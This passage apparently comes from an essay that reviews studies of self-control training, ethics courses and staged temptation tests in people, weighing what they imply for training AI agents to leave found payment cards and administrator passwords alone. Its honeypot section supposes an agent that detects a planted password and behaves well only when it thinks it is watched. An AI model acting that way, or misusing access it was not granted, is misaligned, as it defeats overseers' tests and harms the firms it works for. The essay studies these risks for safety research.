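Ganesan and colleagues found no other benefit. The children did not share more coins with another player, do better at school, or have fewer emotional and behavioural problems. The most relevant measure was a choice between a small reward now and a larger one later. The training did not lead children to choose the later reward more often, even though those with better cognitive control had done so before the training. The Bayes factor of 0.15 is substantial evidence that the training made no difference to this choice. The children came mostly from well-off families, and a longer programme might do more, but an average of 17 sessions was enough to teach them a skill that lasted a year.

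In a more recent trial, even near transfer failed. Edwards, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the effects of inhibitory control training as a universal prevention strategy*, had 62 Australian children collect piles of gold by pressing a key, except when the pile contained a green gem. Another 61 children played a game that didn't require holding back. After 15 sessions, the researchers tested both groups on a game in which they had to hit moles but not an aubergine. The rule has the same form in both games, and only the pictures differ, but the children who had practised holding back did no better at it in the new game than the other children. Edwards and colleagues suspect that the practice was too easy or too short to improve the children's restraint at all, so we can't conclude from this trial that they had learned to hold back only for gems.

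### A cue or a capacity

If people learn to hold back at particular signals, training might work better with the signals that cause them trouble in real life. For example, someone who eats too many crisps might look at pictures of food on a screen and press a key for every picture except those of crisps. Researchers have tried such training with food, alcohol and gambling. Miles and colleagues report that a single session can briefly change how much people snack, drink or gamble, but report no evidence that repeated training has lasting effects. Friese and colleagues left most of this work out of their meta-analysis because researchers usually measured the outcome straight after the training, when people may still remember the exercise or guess what the experimenter hopes to see.

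No trial described here compared training on specific cues with general practice in self-control, so the case for cues combines findings from separate studies. Children kept a trained response to a stop signal for a year but applied it to little else. General training gave a small average benefit, which is smaller in studies with better controls and may be zero. Both findings fit Thorndike's theory that training transfers through shared elements better than Baumeister's comparison of self-control to a muscle. On this evidence, there is little reason to think that thousands of refusals in the sandbox would make an agent more restrained in general.

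The payment card and the password have the same cue, a lack of permission, and it also differs in kind from the cues in the trials. People can hear a tone or see a picture of crisps, but an agent has to infer that it lacks permission from what its instructions do and don't cover.

Teaching people how to resist temptation may work better than having them practise resisting repeatedly. Friese and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of programmes that teach children and adolescents skills such as thinking about a treat in a way that makes it less tempting. The programmes had effects of 0.32 on self-control and 0.27 on delinquency. Cognitive behavioural programmes for young men also teach skills for particular situations. People with good self-control may not be especially good at resisting, however. Miles and colleagues point to research in which such people reported resisting fewer temptations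 than others, apparently because they arrange their lives to meet fewer. An employer can similarly reduce the temptations an AI agent meets, for example by keeping passwords out of log files.

All these methods assume that the person wants to resist. Friese and colleagues observe that someone who has no goal of controlling a behaviour isn't failing at self-control when he does it. The thieving accountant may even need excellent self-control to hide the theft. Ethics courses are meant to change what such a person knows and values.

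## Evaluations of ethics courses, by test and by later conduct

Much of the evidence about ethics courses comes from the training of scientists. A scientist who breaks the rules by inventing data may gain a publication, a grant or a job. In the early 1990s, after several serious cases of misconduct, American agencies began requiring grant holders to train in the responsible conduct of research. Psychologists have since evaluated enough of these courses to pool the results.

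### A typical course and its tests

Mumford (2017), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Responsible Conduct of Research Training*, describes a two-day course that he helped develop at the University of Oklahoma. About 600 students take it each year. Trained senior doctoral students lead ten blocks on subjects such as research guidelines, personal biases and the perspectives of the people a decision affects. The students discuss cases, act out roles and learn strategies for hard decisions, such as predicting consequences and questioning their own motives. These aims are fairly standard. Antes and DuBois, in *Aligning Objectives and Assessment in Responsible Conduct of Research Instruction*, report that at least 80% of an expert panel supported teaching students to solve ethical problems and to develop strategies for avoiding them.

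The Oklahoma students take a test before and after the course. The test has a story set in their own field, followed by three or four events. For each event, students pick two of 8 to 12 possible responses. A story might concern a doctoral student whose main result disappears if she includes two odd measurements. The responses might include deleting the measurements, reporting them with an explanation, or asking a colleague for advice. Examiners score each choice by how ethical it is.

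Other courses use quizzes. Katsarov, Andorno and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Strategies for Research Integrity Training*, quote a multiple-choice question that begins "Which of the following is NOT considered a contribution to a paper?" Many evaluators use the Defining Issues Test, which isn't about research. It presents moral dilemmas and measures which reasons people treat as most important. People score higher if they appeal to principles, such as justice or the prevention of harm, than if they appeal to their own interests or to the law.

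All these tests have the same weakness as written cases, in that students lose nothing by giving the honest answer. Training a language model to give good ethical advice has a similar weakness, because the model may still not follow that advice itself.

### Average gains

In 2009 Alison Antes, Mumford and colleagues pooled 26 evaluations of ethics courses in the sciences, with 3,041 participants. The average effect size was 0.42, and Mumford describes the training as marginally effective. The best courses, with effect sizes of 0.50 to 0.70, lasted more than nine hours, used realistic cases and spread several kinds of exercise over time.

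Logan Watts and colleagues pooled 66 studies in 2017. Katsarov and colleagues then pooled 30 studies in a narrower analysis, which excluded courses in nursing ethics, for instance. They criticised the earlier meta-analyses for averaging different kinds of learning together, and calculated an average for each kind.

| What the test measured | Watts and colleagues | Katsarov and colleagues | Effect sizes in the later analysis |
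|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of rules and concepts | 0.78 | 0.64 | 28 |
| Moral judgment or reasoning | 0.25 for judgment, 0.39 for reasoning | 0.41 | 23 |
| Noticing ethical problems | | 0.42 | 13 |
| Attitudes | | 0.46 | 6 |
| "Behavior" | | 0.69 | 5 |
| All outcomes together | | 0.52 | 75 |

Students gained more in knowledge, which is relatively easy to teach, than in judgment. The gain in judgment was 0.41, or 0.33 after correcting for publication bias. Many of the studies had no control group, and Katsarov and colleagues found signs that this inflates the results, especially for knowledge. The control groups that did exist usually received no training, so attention and expectation may explain some of the gain.

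Conduct is the most important outcome, but the 0.69 for behaviour in the table is much weaker evidence of what scientists do in their laboratories than you would expect from the label. Katsarov and colleagues counted planned as well as actual behaviour, along with moral courage and people's confidence that they could act well. One study counted how carelessly people filled in a questionnaire. The figure also comes from only 121 people.

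Watts and colleagues found that courses of under 8 hours worked better than courses of 16 hours or more, with effects of 0.61 and 0.39. Katsarov and colleagues suspect this is because many of the short courses tested knowledge, while many of the long ones tested judgment, which is harder to improve. When they analysed knowledge and judgment separately, course length made no clear difference to either.

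Business schools' evaluations of their ethics courses provide no better evidence about conduct. *A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* (2009) reports a minimal overall effect on perceptions, behaviour and awareness. *What is Working, What is Not, and What We Need to Know* (2017) is more positive about focused workshops for professionals, but reports considerable problems with many of the measures evaluators used.

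### Emotional practice and detached discussion

Katsarov and colleagues divided the courses into three kinds. Theoretical courses gave students no concrete problems to work on. Deliberative courses had them discuss concrete problems but left out the psychological and emotional side. Practical courses, which might use role play or an interactive novel, had them think about how they would deal with a problem themselves, including how they would feel.

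| Kind of course | Knowledge | Judgment | Attitudes, noticing and behaviour combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | 0.53 | Too few studies | 0.30 |
| Deliberative | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| Practical | 1.01 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The difference in judgment is surprising because half of the 99 research integrity teachers surveyed in Europe regarded case discussion as the best method. Yet students in deliberative courses hardly improved at the kind of reasoning they had practised.

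One possible reason is that a detached discussion leaves out what makes the real decision hard. A student discussing someone else's spoiled data can easily agree that they belong in the paper. If she has to imagine that the data are hers, that her funding ends in June and that her supervisor is waiting, she practises deciding while she has a reason to decide badly. In Barnett and Ceci's terms, this brings the functional context of the exercise closer to that of the real setting.

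However, the evidence for this explanation is indirect. Nobody assigned the courses to teaching methods at random, and the practical ones may have had better teachers or keener students. Katsarov and colleagues tried to adjust for other differences with statistical models, but they chose the best from hundreds of candidates. Their chosen model for judgment explained 98% of the variation between only 23 effect sizes. With so many attempts and so few data points, a model can easily fit by chance. The simple averages of 0.13 and 0.63 don't depend on that model, and their confidence intervals don't overlap. The difference is therefore probably real, but the emotional practice may not have caused it.

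Ethics courses with many cases were no better than courses with few. Katsarov and colleagues suggest that teachers who cover many cases may cover them superficially. If the same applies to AI agents, training one on a thousand versions of the stored payment card case with different prices might teach it little more than the first fifty would.

Second, having students apply official guidelines improved their knowledge but not their judgment, and courses that taught no guidelines did best across all outcomes combined. Katsarov and colleagues think people may resist values they did not arrive at themselves, or may stop thinking once they have a rule to rely on. A course could still make people more likely to obey a rule without improving their judgment scores, so these results are less discouraging for a proposal to teach agents rules than they look. Many judgment tests give a lower score to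 someone who refuses because the law forbids an act than to someone who refuses on principle, even though both refuse, which is what matters for restraint.

### When ordinary universities teach the course

Many of the courses in the 2009 meta-analysis had outside funding, and their teachers may have put unusual effort into them. Antes, Mumford and others therefore tested courses that universities were already running. For *Evaluating the effects that existing instruction on responsible conduct of research* (Antes, Wang and colleagues, 2010), they contacted more than 200 teachers at 21 research universities and medical schools. Forty enrolled their courses, and 173 participants completed a test of ethical decisions like the one at Oklahoma.

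The participants did not make more ethical choices after the courses. Mumford gives the effect as −0.08, which is practically zero. Their choices on business matters, such as bidding for contracts, became less ethical. They paid more attention to the situation and their own motives, but were less inclined to seek help or consider other people's perspectives. They also became more willing to endorse deception, retaliation and avoiding personal responsibility.

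Antes and colleagues offer several explanations for the harm. The courses may have led students to overemphasize avoiding ethical problems, or made them too confident that they could handle such problems alone. Students may also have come to think that taking a course made them ethical, and examined their own choices less carefully. The second explanation fits the drop in seeking help. A similar drop would be bad in the sandbox agent, since asking before using the card is one of the two things its trainers reward.

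The harmful effects are less certain than the lack of benefit. The researchers tested the same people before and after a course, so those people may have taken less care over the second test. The researchers also looked at many outcomes, so a few could have worsened by chance. Only a fifth of the teachers they contacted took part, but teachers who volunteer are probably more confident in their courses than those who don't, which makes the lack of overall gain harder to dismiss.

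At Oklahoma the average gain was 0.91, and the course kept its results for five years despite changes of instructor. Some of the difference may be due to better teaching. But the test can be scored for the same strategies the course teaches, and the same researchers developed both, so the gain is closer to near transfer than it looks. Mumford also reports that after the course began, complaints of misconduct reached the graduate dean more quickly, fewer of them were false, and they came from students who had completed the course. These are encouraging signs about behavior outside the classroom, but he gives no counts and no comparison with another university.

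*Effects of a Novel Responsible Conduct of Research Training Program* (2026) describes a trial of a revised course meant to help 195 doctoral students in biology and biomedicine apply their training after they left the classroom. The course was based partly on the idea that people need reminders. Once a month for five months, a randomly chosen group of the students wrote about a recent professional challenge, what they had done about it, and how they intended to use the course's strategies in future. Most of the 11 students the researchers interviewed thought the exercise had made them more reflective. But the students who did the exercise did not report using the strategies more than those who did not.

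More hopefully, students in the trial who had low scores before the course were still scoring higher than they had at the start six months after it. But as in Muraven's trial, some of this gain may just be regression to the mean.

### A licensing exam and later misconduct

According to Mumford, evaluators rarely measure real misconduct because it is infrequent and observing it raises ethical problems. University records are hard to obtain and may take years to show any effect of a course. To find out whether ethics training changes conduct, researchers need a large group of people whose training differed and a public record of what they did afterwards.

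American financial advisers handle other people's savings and can often earn more by serving a client badly. To qualify, many take an exam that covers technical material as well as rules and ethics, including the duty to put the client's interests first. In 2010 the organisation that designs the exam cut the share of questions on rules and ethics from about 80% to about 50% and added technical questions in their place. Advisers who qualified before the change therefore had more reason to study ethics than those who qualified after it.

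*Can ethics be taught?* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) used this change to compare advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year but had passed different versions of the exam. The data covered nearly 1.2 million advisers and other financial representatives, according to Insurance Journal's *Teaching Ethics* (2019). Those who had passed the older version, with more ethics in it, were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct, which Wealth Professional describes as including fraud, theft and deception.

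Comparing advisers within the same employer strengthens the study, because firms differ greatly in what they tolerate. But advisers were not randomly assigned to the two exams. Those who took the older exam entered the profession before or during the financial crisis, and those who took the newer one entered after it, when the work may have attracted different people. The researchers report that a change in who chose to qualify does not seem to explain the result. The exam also gained technical questions as it lost ethical ones, so the study can't fully separate the effects of the two changes. Finally, the study measures only recorded misconduct, so it could have found the same result if studying ethics had taught some advisers to hide their offences better.

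Kowaleski and colleagues argue that the exam not only taught advisers particular rules but also changed what they considered acceptable. In a statement from MIT Sloan, Sutherland says that training can make people value their reputation more and make misconduct psychologically harder. Advisers who had taken the older exam were also more likely to leave employers during scandals. This supports the idea that their attitudes had changed, since no rule required them to resign. Leaving also resembles the behavior of people with good self-control, who have been found to arrange their lives to meet fewer temptations.

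This is the most encouraging human result so far for the safety proposal. Preparing for questions about clients' money, with no money at risk, seems to have affected how advisers behaved for years in a job involving real money. But the questions and the job dealt with the same subject, and the advisers knew that regulators and clients might catch misconduct.

Cutting misconduct by a quarter is a large benefit from a few exam questions, and a regulator would welcome it, but three quarters of the misconduct remained. If an AI agent with administrator passwords at thousands of firms still misused them three quarters as often as before, few of those firms would keep it. The average also doesn't show which offences the exam prevented. They could have been mostly minor, with no change among advisers who had the chance to steal large sums.

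### Lunch after a class on meat

Professional ethicists don't seem to behave better than their colleagues. *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) compared 198 ethicists with other philosophers and with professors in other departments on eight matters, such as voting, giving to charity and answering students' emails. The ethicists held stricter views on some of these, particularly eating meat, but didn't behave clearly better on any of them.

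Schwitzgebel then tested, with Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, whether an ordinary class could change what students do (*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, 2020). They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article on the topic, could watch a related video, and took part in a 50-minute discussion. The charity group was an active control. The researchers later asked the students for their opinions and obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts from before and after the class for 495 of them.

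In a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, the same three philosophers taught the topic to 730 students, half of whom also watched a film with factory-farm footage. They compared the receipts of 113 of these students with those of 226 students who had not taken the class. The table shows what share of purchases of $4.99 or more, roughly the price of a meal, contained meat.

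| Students | Agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | Meals with meat before | Meals with meat after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, meat class | 43% | 52% | 45% |
| First study, charity class | 29% | 52% | 52% |
| Follow-up, meat class | 54%, up from 37% before | 51% | 42% |

In the follow-up, the students who had not taken the class bought as much meat as before.

The first study has the strongest design of any in this section. The researchers decided who studied which topic, so an existing interest in vegetarianism can't explain the difference, and the receipts record what students bought rather than what they said they bought. The main weakness is that the receipts cover little more than a third of the students and only food bought on campus, so some students may have eaten meat elsewhere. The researchers also tried to measure food choices with vouchers, but too few students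 used them to give a clear result. The follow-up is weaker because its comparison group was not randomly chosen, but it found a similar drop.

One class therefore led students to give up meat in about seven of every hundred meals, which is a lot for an article and an hour of discussion. The effect is still small compared with the change in opinion. In the first study, the meat group was 14 percentage points more likely than the charity group to call factory-farmed meat unethical, and far more of its members held that view than changed what they ate.

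The effect may last longer than the few weeks such receipts usually cover. The economists Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Bustamante gave students a single talk about meat, health and climate change, and found they were still buying less meat three years later. The talk focused more on the consequences of eating meat than on the ethics of treating animals, so the study isn't a direct test of an ethics class.

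Giving up a chicken sandwich differs from the restraint an agent needs, because nobody had forbidden the students to eat meat and another dish was on the same menu. The class was also about the exact act the researchers measured, and as with Thorndike's rectangles, the students improved on what they had studied. The charity group discussed ethics just as seriously but bought as much meat as before, so there was no sign that thinking about ethics in general made students more careful about meat.

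### Ethics training during a war

Soldiers face temptations with far higher stakes, often when they are angry or afraid. In *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (2011), Christopher Warner and colleagues evaluated a course for an American infantry brigade of about 3,500 soldiers in Iraq. The soldiers took it seven or eight months into a 15-month deployment with heavy fighting. They watched film clips and then discussed them with their own leaders.

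Before the training, 397 randomly selected soldiers completed an anonymous survey. Three months afterward, the researchers invited another 500, and 421 took part. The share who reported unnecessarily damaging or destroying private property fell from 13.6% to 5.0%. The share who said they would report a member of their unit for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36% to 59%.

The survey recorded only the misconduct that soldiers admitted. Their leaders had just told them in person that such conduct was unacceptable, which gave them a reason to behave better but also a reason to hide misconduct. Anonymity makes hiding it less likely but may not eliminate the problem. If the reported reduction in property damage is real, the training had a larger effect than the advisers' exam, and under much greater stress.

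Training can also push self-reports in the other direction. *Association between a graduate-level ethics course and engineering students' priorities, ethical awareness* describes a survey in which people who had taken an engineering ethics course at Virginia Tech were more likely to report having behaved unethically than graduates of the same programmes who had not. The course may have made them more honest about their past or better at recognising what counted as unethical. They had also chosen to take it, so they may have differed from the start. We therefore can't infer much about people's conduct from a change in how much misconduct they report.

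The other weakness of the military study is that it had no untrained group for comparison over the same months, because every soldier in the brigade received the training. Warner and colleagues found that the frequency and intensity of combat predicted unethical conduct better than anything else they measured. If the fighting eased between the two surveys, misconduct could have fallen even without the training.

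Even if the improvement was real, the course may have worked by changing what soldiers expected from their commanders. A soldier who hears his own captain condemn the destruction of a family's house learns about ethics, but he also learns that he would likely face consequences for doing the same. The second lesson might not restrain him when the captain is away. We can't tell from the study which lesson produced the improvement, and we would have the same difficulty with an AI agent that learned restraint from trainers who scored every run.

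### Studies with both kinds of result

Test scores would be an easy substitute for years of records if people who improved on a test also behaved better, but there are too few studies here to establish that. The evaluations of research courses include many test scores but almost no data on conduct. The data on advisers include a record of conduct but no measure of how much ethics each adviser had learned. Among the main studies here, only the meat and battlefield studies have both kinds of result, and in the battlefield study both come from the same questionnaire.

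In those studies attitudes and conduct moved in the same direction, so a course that changes what people think can also change what they do. But these were average changes, and the students who changed their minds about factory farming need not have been the ones who stopped buying meat. The ethics professors are another reason for caution, since they held stricter views but did not clearly behave better.

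Measuring attitudes may also miss differences between two teaching methods. In the follow-up on meat, students who saw the factory-farm footage were no more likely to call factory-farmed meat unethical than students who had only read and discussed the article. Their meat purchases may have fallen further, but the groups were too small to be sure. If the difference is real, someone who judged the film by the questionnaire alone would have wrongly concluded that it was useless.

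Research on scientists outside these trials is no clearer. *Reliability and validation of an attitude scale regarding responsible conduct in research*, a study of researchers in the Arab region, describes the findings on ethics education and later misconduct as mixed. A few evaluators in medicine have observed trainees' conduct. *Effects of counseling professional ethics principles on midwifery professional codes of ethics* cites a study in which students took a 12-hour ethics workshop, and ethics professors then spent three months attending the morning meetings where the students presented patients. Afterwards, the students respected patients' privacy and followed several other rules in more than three quarters of cases. The study measured conduct with real patients, but the students had little to gain by revealing a patient's name and knew that others in the room were listening.

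People find it much easier to behave well when they know someone is watching, and waiting for official records takes years. Researchers can avoid both problems with unannounced tests, as psychologists did when they gave schoolchildren chances to cheat in what appeared to be private.

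## Unannounced tests with staged temptations

An unannounced test of a person and a honeypot evaluation of an AI model both work only if the subject believes that the opportunity is real and that nobody is watching. If a child notices the observer behind the door, or an agent works out that a tester planted the password in the log file, the test shows only how they behave when they know they are being tested. When the deception works, the tester knows what the subject could have taken and can count every failure, which is impossible with complaints or court records. AI models are easier to test repeatedly than children, because a tester can return a model to the same state a thousand times, whereas a child remembers earlier tests.

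### Chances to cheat, lie and steal

In the 1920s the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May directed the Character Education Inquiry, a five-year project at Teachers College, Columbia University. For the first part, *Studies in Deceit* (1928), they and their colleagues gave nearly 11,000 children aged 8 to 16 chances to cheat, lie and steal in classrooms, at home, in athletic contests and at parties.

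Most of the tests relied on the researchers secretly knowing something that the child thought only he knew. In one, they collected the papers from a written test, recorded the answers, and then returned the papers with an answer key so the children could mark their own work. Any changed answer was evidence of cheating. In another, children had to make pencil marks inside small circles with their eyes shut, and a child who hit nearly all the circles had almost certainly peeped. To test for stealing, the researchers handed out boxes of puzzles, each containing a coin that the child didn't need for the puzzles. The children returned the boxes themselves, unaware that the researchers could tell who had used each one. The researchers also asked children whether they had cheated, which gave the cheaters a chance to lie.

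Very few children were always honest or always dishonest. The correlation between one kind of test and another averaged about 0.23, so a child's conduct in one situation accounted for only about 5% of the differences between children in another. Whether a child copied from an answer key predicted fairly well whether they would copy from a key again, but poorly whether they would keep the coin. Hartshorne and May concluded that children learn honesty as a set of habits tied to particular situations, much as Thorndike and Woodworth had concluded about judging areas. If AI agents resemble these children, we can't predict much about what an agent would do with a password from how it has handled payment cards.

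The Inquiry also found little evidence that the character education of its time worked. Hartshorne and May devised written tests of moral knowledge, described in *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong* (1927), and found only a weak link between children's scores and their conduct. Children who went regularly to Sunday school or belonged to clubs meant to build character did not clearly cheat less than others. Older children were, if anything, slightly less honest than younger ones. Hartshorne and May concluded that urging children to be honest, or discussing ideals with them, has no necessary connection with how they behave. But they did not randomly assign children to such lessons, so other differences between the children who had them and those who hadn't could have hidden a modest benefit.

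### How much a single test can predict

Later researchers reanalysed the correlations and found more consistency than the average of 0.23 suggests. Maller, who had worked on the Inquiry, applied Charles Spearman's method for finding a common factor behind different mental tests. He found signs of one behind the character tests too, and described it as a readiness to give up an immediate gain for a larger one later. Roger Burton, in *Generality of honesty reconsidered* (1963), kept only the more reliable tests and found that a single factor accounted for roughly 35% to 43% of the variation in children's results. He still thought the situation mattered a great deal.

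A general tendency to be honest is compatible with low correlations between single tests, because one test measures the tendency badly, just as one sum is a bad measure of a pupil's arithmetic. Adding tests together helps. If every pair of tests has the same correlation *r*, then a child's total on *k* tests correlates with the total on *k* other tests as follows:

correlation between totals = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

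With *r* = 0.23 and nine tests in each set, the result is 0.73. So how often a child gives in over nine staged temptations can predict fairly well how often the child will give in over another nine.

The safety proposal needs more than this, because one use of the administrator's password could do irreversible damage. On the same assumption, the total over any number of tests can't correlate with behaviour on one new occasion by more than the square root of *r*, about 0.48. A company that has run a thousand different honeypots may therefore have a good estimate of how often its agent misbehaves, but still be unable to predict whether it will misbehave with this password. A very low failure rate would be reassuring about a single real occasion only if that occasion resembled the staged ones.

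### Saying the rule and following it

Psychologists who teach gun safety to young children can't let a four-year-old practise with a loaded pistol, just as AI trainers can't let an agent practise on a real firm's cloud account. The psychologists use a replica or a disabled gun instead, and later leave one where the child will find it while apparently alone.

The best-known American programme is Eddie Eagle, which the National Rifle Association began in 1988. According to *Stop, don't touch, run away!*, a critical paper on such programmes, it consists mainly of an eight-minute cartoon, with accompanying activities. Children learn four steps for when they find a gun: stop, don't touch it, leave the area and tell an adult.

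In *An evaluation of two procedures for training skills to prevent gun play* (2004), Michael Himle, Raymond Miltenberger and two colleagues compared Eddie Eagle with a programme in which children rehearsed the steps. They randomly assigned 31 children aged four and five to one of the programmes or to no training. Then they asked the children to say the rule, had them act it out under supervision, and observed them in a realistic situation where they came across a gun.

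| Programme | Did children learn to say the rule? | Did they follow it in a supervised role play? | Did they follow it when they found a gun? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eddie Eagle | Yes | No | No |
| Rehearsal | Yes | Yes | No |

Someone who only quizzed the children would have concluded that both programmes worked, and someone who stopped at the role play would have recommended rehearsal. The children who had rehearsed knew the rule and could follow it, but they didn't do so on their own. They may not have thought of the rule without an adult to prompt them, like the students who forgot the general's story, or they may have remembered it and wanted to hold the gun anyway. The trial can't show which explanation is right.

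A longer course did no better. *Teaching firearm safety to children* (2002) reports a randomised trial in which 34 children aged four to seven took a week-long course and 36 did not. Researchers then watched pairs of the children play in a room containing a semiautomatic pistol. In 53% of the pairs the children played with the gun, and those who had taken the course were no less likely to do so.

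### Correction on the spot

The rehearsal programme is a form of behavioural skills training, which has four steps. Lee, Vladescu and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Behavioral Skills Training on the Stimulus Control of Gun Safety*, describe a version that took about 13 minutes:

1. Instruction: the trainer shows the child a replica gun, explains that it is dangerous, and has the child repeat the rule.
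2. Modelling: the trainer walks up to the gun, stops without touching it, moves three metres away and tells an adult what she found.
3. Rehearsal: the child does the same.
4. Feedback: the trainer praises what the child did correctly and corrects the rest, and they repeat the exercise until the child has done everything correctly five times in a row.

The trainer then tests the child without warning, sending him to play in a room where the gun is lying on a table and staying out of sight. If the child touches the gun or doesn't tell anyone about it, the trainer walks in, explains the mistake, and has him practise the correct response right there until he has done it three times in a row. Psychologists call this in situ training.

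*Teaching safety skills to children to prevent gun play* (2004), by Himle and the same colleagues, tested this combination on eight children aged four and five. Three followed the rule after rehearsal alone, and the other five needed correction on the spot. All eight then followed it, both in the setting where they had been corrected and in a different one, and still did so two to eight weeks later. The study had no untrained group, but the researchers started training each child at a different time. If each child improves only after their training begins, growing up or getting used to the tests is unlikely to explain the improvement.

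A later experiment suggests that the correction may matter more than the rehearsal. Miltenberger, Gross and colleagues (2009), in *Evaluating behavioral skills training with and without simulated in situ training*, taught one group of children the four steps, and taught another group the same steps with a simulated version of the correction. On the first unannounced test, neither group did better than children with no training. The researchers then gave real correction to every child who had failed, including those in the untrained group, and all three groups improved significantly. Later, another child dared them to play with the gun, and a high percentage still followed the rule.

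Real correction differs from the simulated kind in three ways that could explain this. It happens when the child has just found a gun, so he connects the rule with that situation instead of with a lesson. It also shows him that he has just broken a rule he could recite. And it teaches him that an adult may be watching when he thinks he is alone. The first two effects should help with any gun he finds, but the third might not help once he is sure nobody is there.

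Real correction may not always be necessary. Maxfield, Miltenberger and Novotny (2019), in *Evaluating Small-scale Simulation for Training Firearm Safety Skills*, used a small-scale simulation to train three children aged three to five. Two passed the test in a real setting after one round of training, and the third passed after a booster. Three children are too few to overturn the earlier result, but their results show that some children can carry over what they learn from pretending.

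### A gun in other places

Lee and colleagues tested how far a corrected child's restraint extends. They trained three children aged four to six in the basements of their homes, always in the same situation, with the gun on a table and nobody else in the room. Two of the three needed correction on the spot. The researchers then tried four situations that the children had not practised:

- A parent was in the room, looking at a phone or playing with the child.
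- The child had to fetch something from under the television, and the gun was there.
- A parent handled the gun, for example by cleaning it, then put it down near the child and left.
- A brother, sister or friend held out the gun and urged the child to play with it.

All three children left the gun alone and told an adult every time. Before the training, none of them had followed the whole rule in any situation, and each had touched the gun at least once.

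The researchers also used a hair dryer of similar shape and colour, and taught the children that they could stay and play if they found it. Afterwards, the children reported the gun but not the hair dryer, so they had not become wary of every strange object. A curriculum for AI agents needs a similar check, such as including invoices that the agent is supposed to pay.

This is unusually good transfer, especially in the test with a friend's encouragement. But every test took place in the same basement with the same replica gun, and Lee and colleagues point out that these shared features may have prompted the children's response. The children also had little reason to believe that a gun in that basement had nothing to do with the people who had trained them there. The researchers did not test the children again later.

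Small samples are common in this research. *Firearm injury and young children*, a review, lists recent training studies, two with 5 children each and one with 18 pairs of parent and child. Studies this small can show that a method sometimes works, but not how often it would fail among thousands of children. *Study protocol*, the plan for a trial of an online firearms course, cites two systematic reviews suggesting that most programmes for children don't work. Many either had no effect or taught children facts without making their behaviour safer.

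### A one-minute video

A much larger trial found that children can learn some restraint from a single minute of instruction. *Study finds how to reduce risk of kids playing with a found gun* (Grabmeier, 2023) describes how Sophie Kjærvik and Brad Bushman of Ohio State University recruited 226 children aged 8 to 12, in pairs who already knew each other. At home, half the pairs watched a police chief in uniform talk about gun safety for a minute, and the other half watched her talk about car safety. A week later, each pair spent 20 minutes in a laboratory furnished as a playroom, while the researchers and parents watched through a hidden camera. Two real but disabled handguns lay in an unlocked filing cabinet, and 216 of the children found them.

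| What the children did | Gun-safety video | Car-safety video |
|---|---|---|
| Told an adult | 34% | 11% |
| Touched a gun | 39% | 67% |
| Pulled the trigger | 9% | 30% |
| Average time holding the gun, if they touched it | 42 seconds | 100 seconds |

The design is stronger than in the earlier studies because the researchers assigned the videos at random and used the car video, with the same speaker and length, as an active control. The message was also very specific. KTVZ's *A one-minute video reduced kids’ unsafe behavior around guns, study finds* quotes the chief telling children not to pick up or move a real gun but to find an adult.

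The result seems to contradict the finding that even a week-long course did nothing. Age may explain part of the difference, since a ten-year-old can remember and apply an instruction better than a four-year-old. Bushman also suggests that a police chief is more persuasive than the cartoon bird Eddie Eagle, but the trial did not compare the two. The trial with 31 children could also easily have missed an effect as large as the video's, because its three groups had only about ten children each. In groups that small, rates of 11% and 34% would mean roughly one child and three.

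The studies also set different standards for success. Miltenberger's group kept training each child until the child followed the whole rule, whereas Kjærvik and Bushman compared percentages. Most of the children who saw the gun-safety video failed by the smaller studies' standard, since two thirds still told no adult and more than a third touched a gun. JournalFeed's *Does a Gun Safety Video Make Kids Safer Around Actual Guns?* reports that 41 children across both groups pulled the trigger a total of 1,222 times, a third of those times with the gun pointed at themselves or someone else.

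The test may also not have been fully private. The children had watched a video for a study and then found a gun while visiting the same researchers, so some may have connected the two. If so, the visit gave them a hint, like the one that helped students solve the radiation problem. They would get no such hint if they found a gun in a friend's bedroom six months later, and the trial measured behaviour only a week after the video. *Safety Videos Might Make Kids More Careful Around Guns, Study Suggests* quotes the paediatrician Lois Lee, who warns that children won't necessarily follow rules they have learned and advises parents to lock guns away.

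### Simulated phishing emails

Employers run staged tests on a far larger scale. Phishing emails trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files, and many organisations send their staff harmless imitations. Anyone who clicks a link in one sees a page explaining the mistake, which is the same on-the-spot correction that worked with children.

An employee who clicks the link in a phishing test has usually been fooled and isn't knowingly breaking a rule to gain something. The tests therefore show whether people notice without prompting that a situation calls for caution, which the agent with the log file must also do. They show much less about whether people would give up something they wanted.

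Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, studied 14,733 randomly selected employees of a large company for 15 months. Each received eight simulated phishing emails, and half of the employees saw a training page whenever they fell for one. The training made employees slightly more likely to fall for the emails. Those in the training group clicked on about 6.1% of the emails (3,593 clicks), compared with about 5.2% (3,087 clicks) in the control group. They also more often went on to do something dangerous, such as entering a password (2,730 times compared with 2,155).

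Nobody had to read the page, so the trial shows only that voluntary training of this kind failed. The researchers suspect the training gave people a false sense of security. Of the employees who remembered the page in a later questionnaire, 43% said it had made them feel safe. But only 151 of the 1,000 people who received the questionnaire completed it, so this is weak support for the explanation.

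Reminders worked much better. The researchers also randomly assigned the employees to three groups, two of which saw a warning on top of each simulated email. The group without a warning clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 times for the group with a short warning and 1,289 for the group with a detailed one. Like the hint in Gick and Holyoak's experiment, the warnings signaled when to use what people already knew. They may also have revealed the test, because the company put them only on its simulated emails. Lain and colleagues note that some employees may have learned to associate the warnings with exercises.

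The second large trial took place at UC San Diego Health, a medical centre with many kinds of staff. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of simulated phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees. The organisation had randomly assigned each employee to one of four kinds of training page or to a control group, who saw only an error message when they clicked. On average, trained employees failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is tiny compared with the differences between emails. The table shows six of the ten emails and averages the four training groups.

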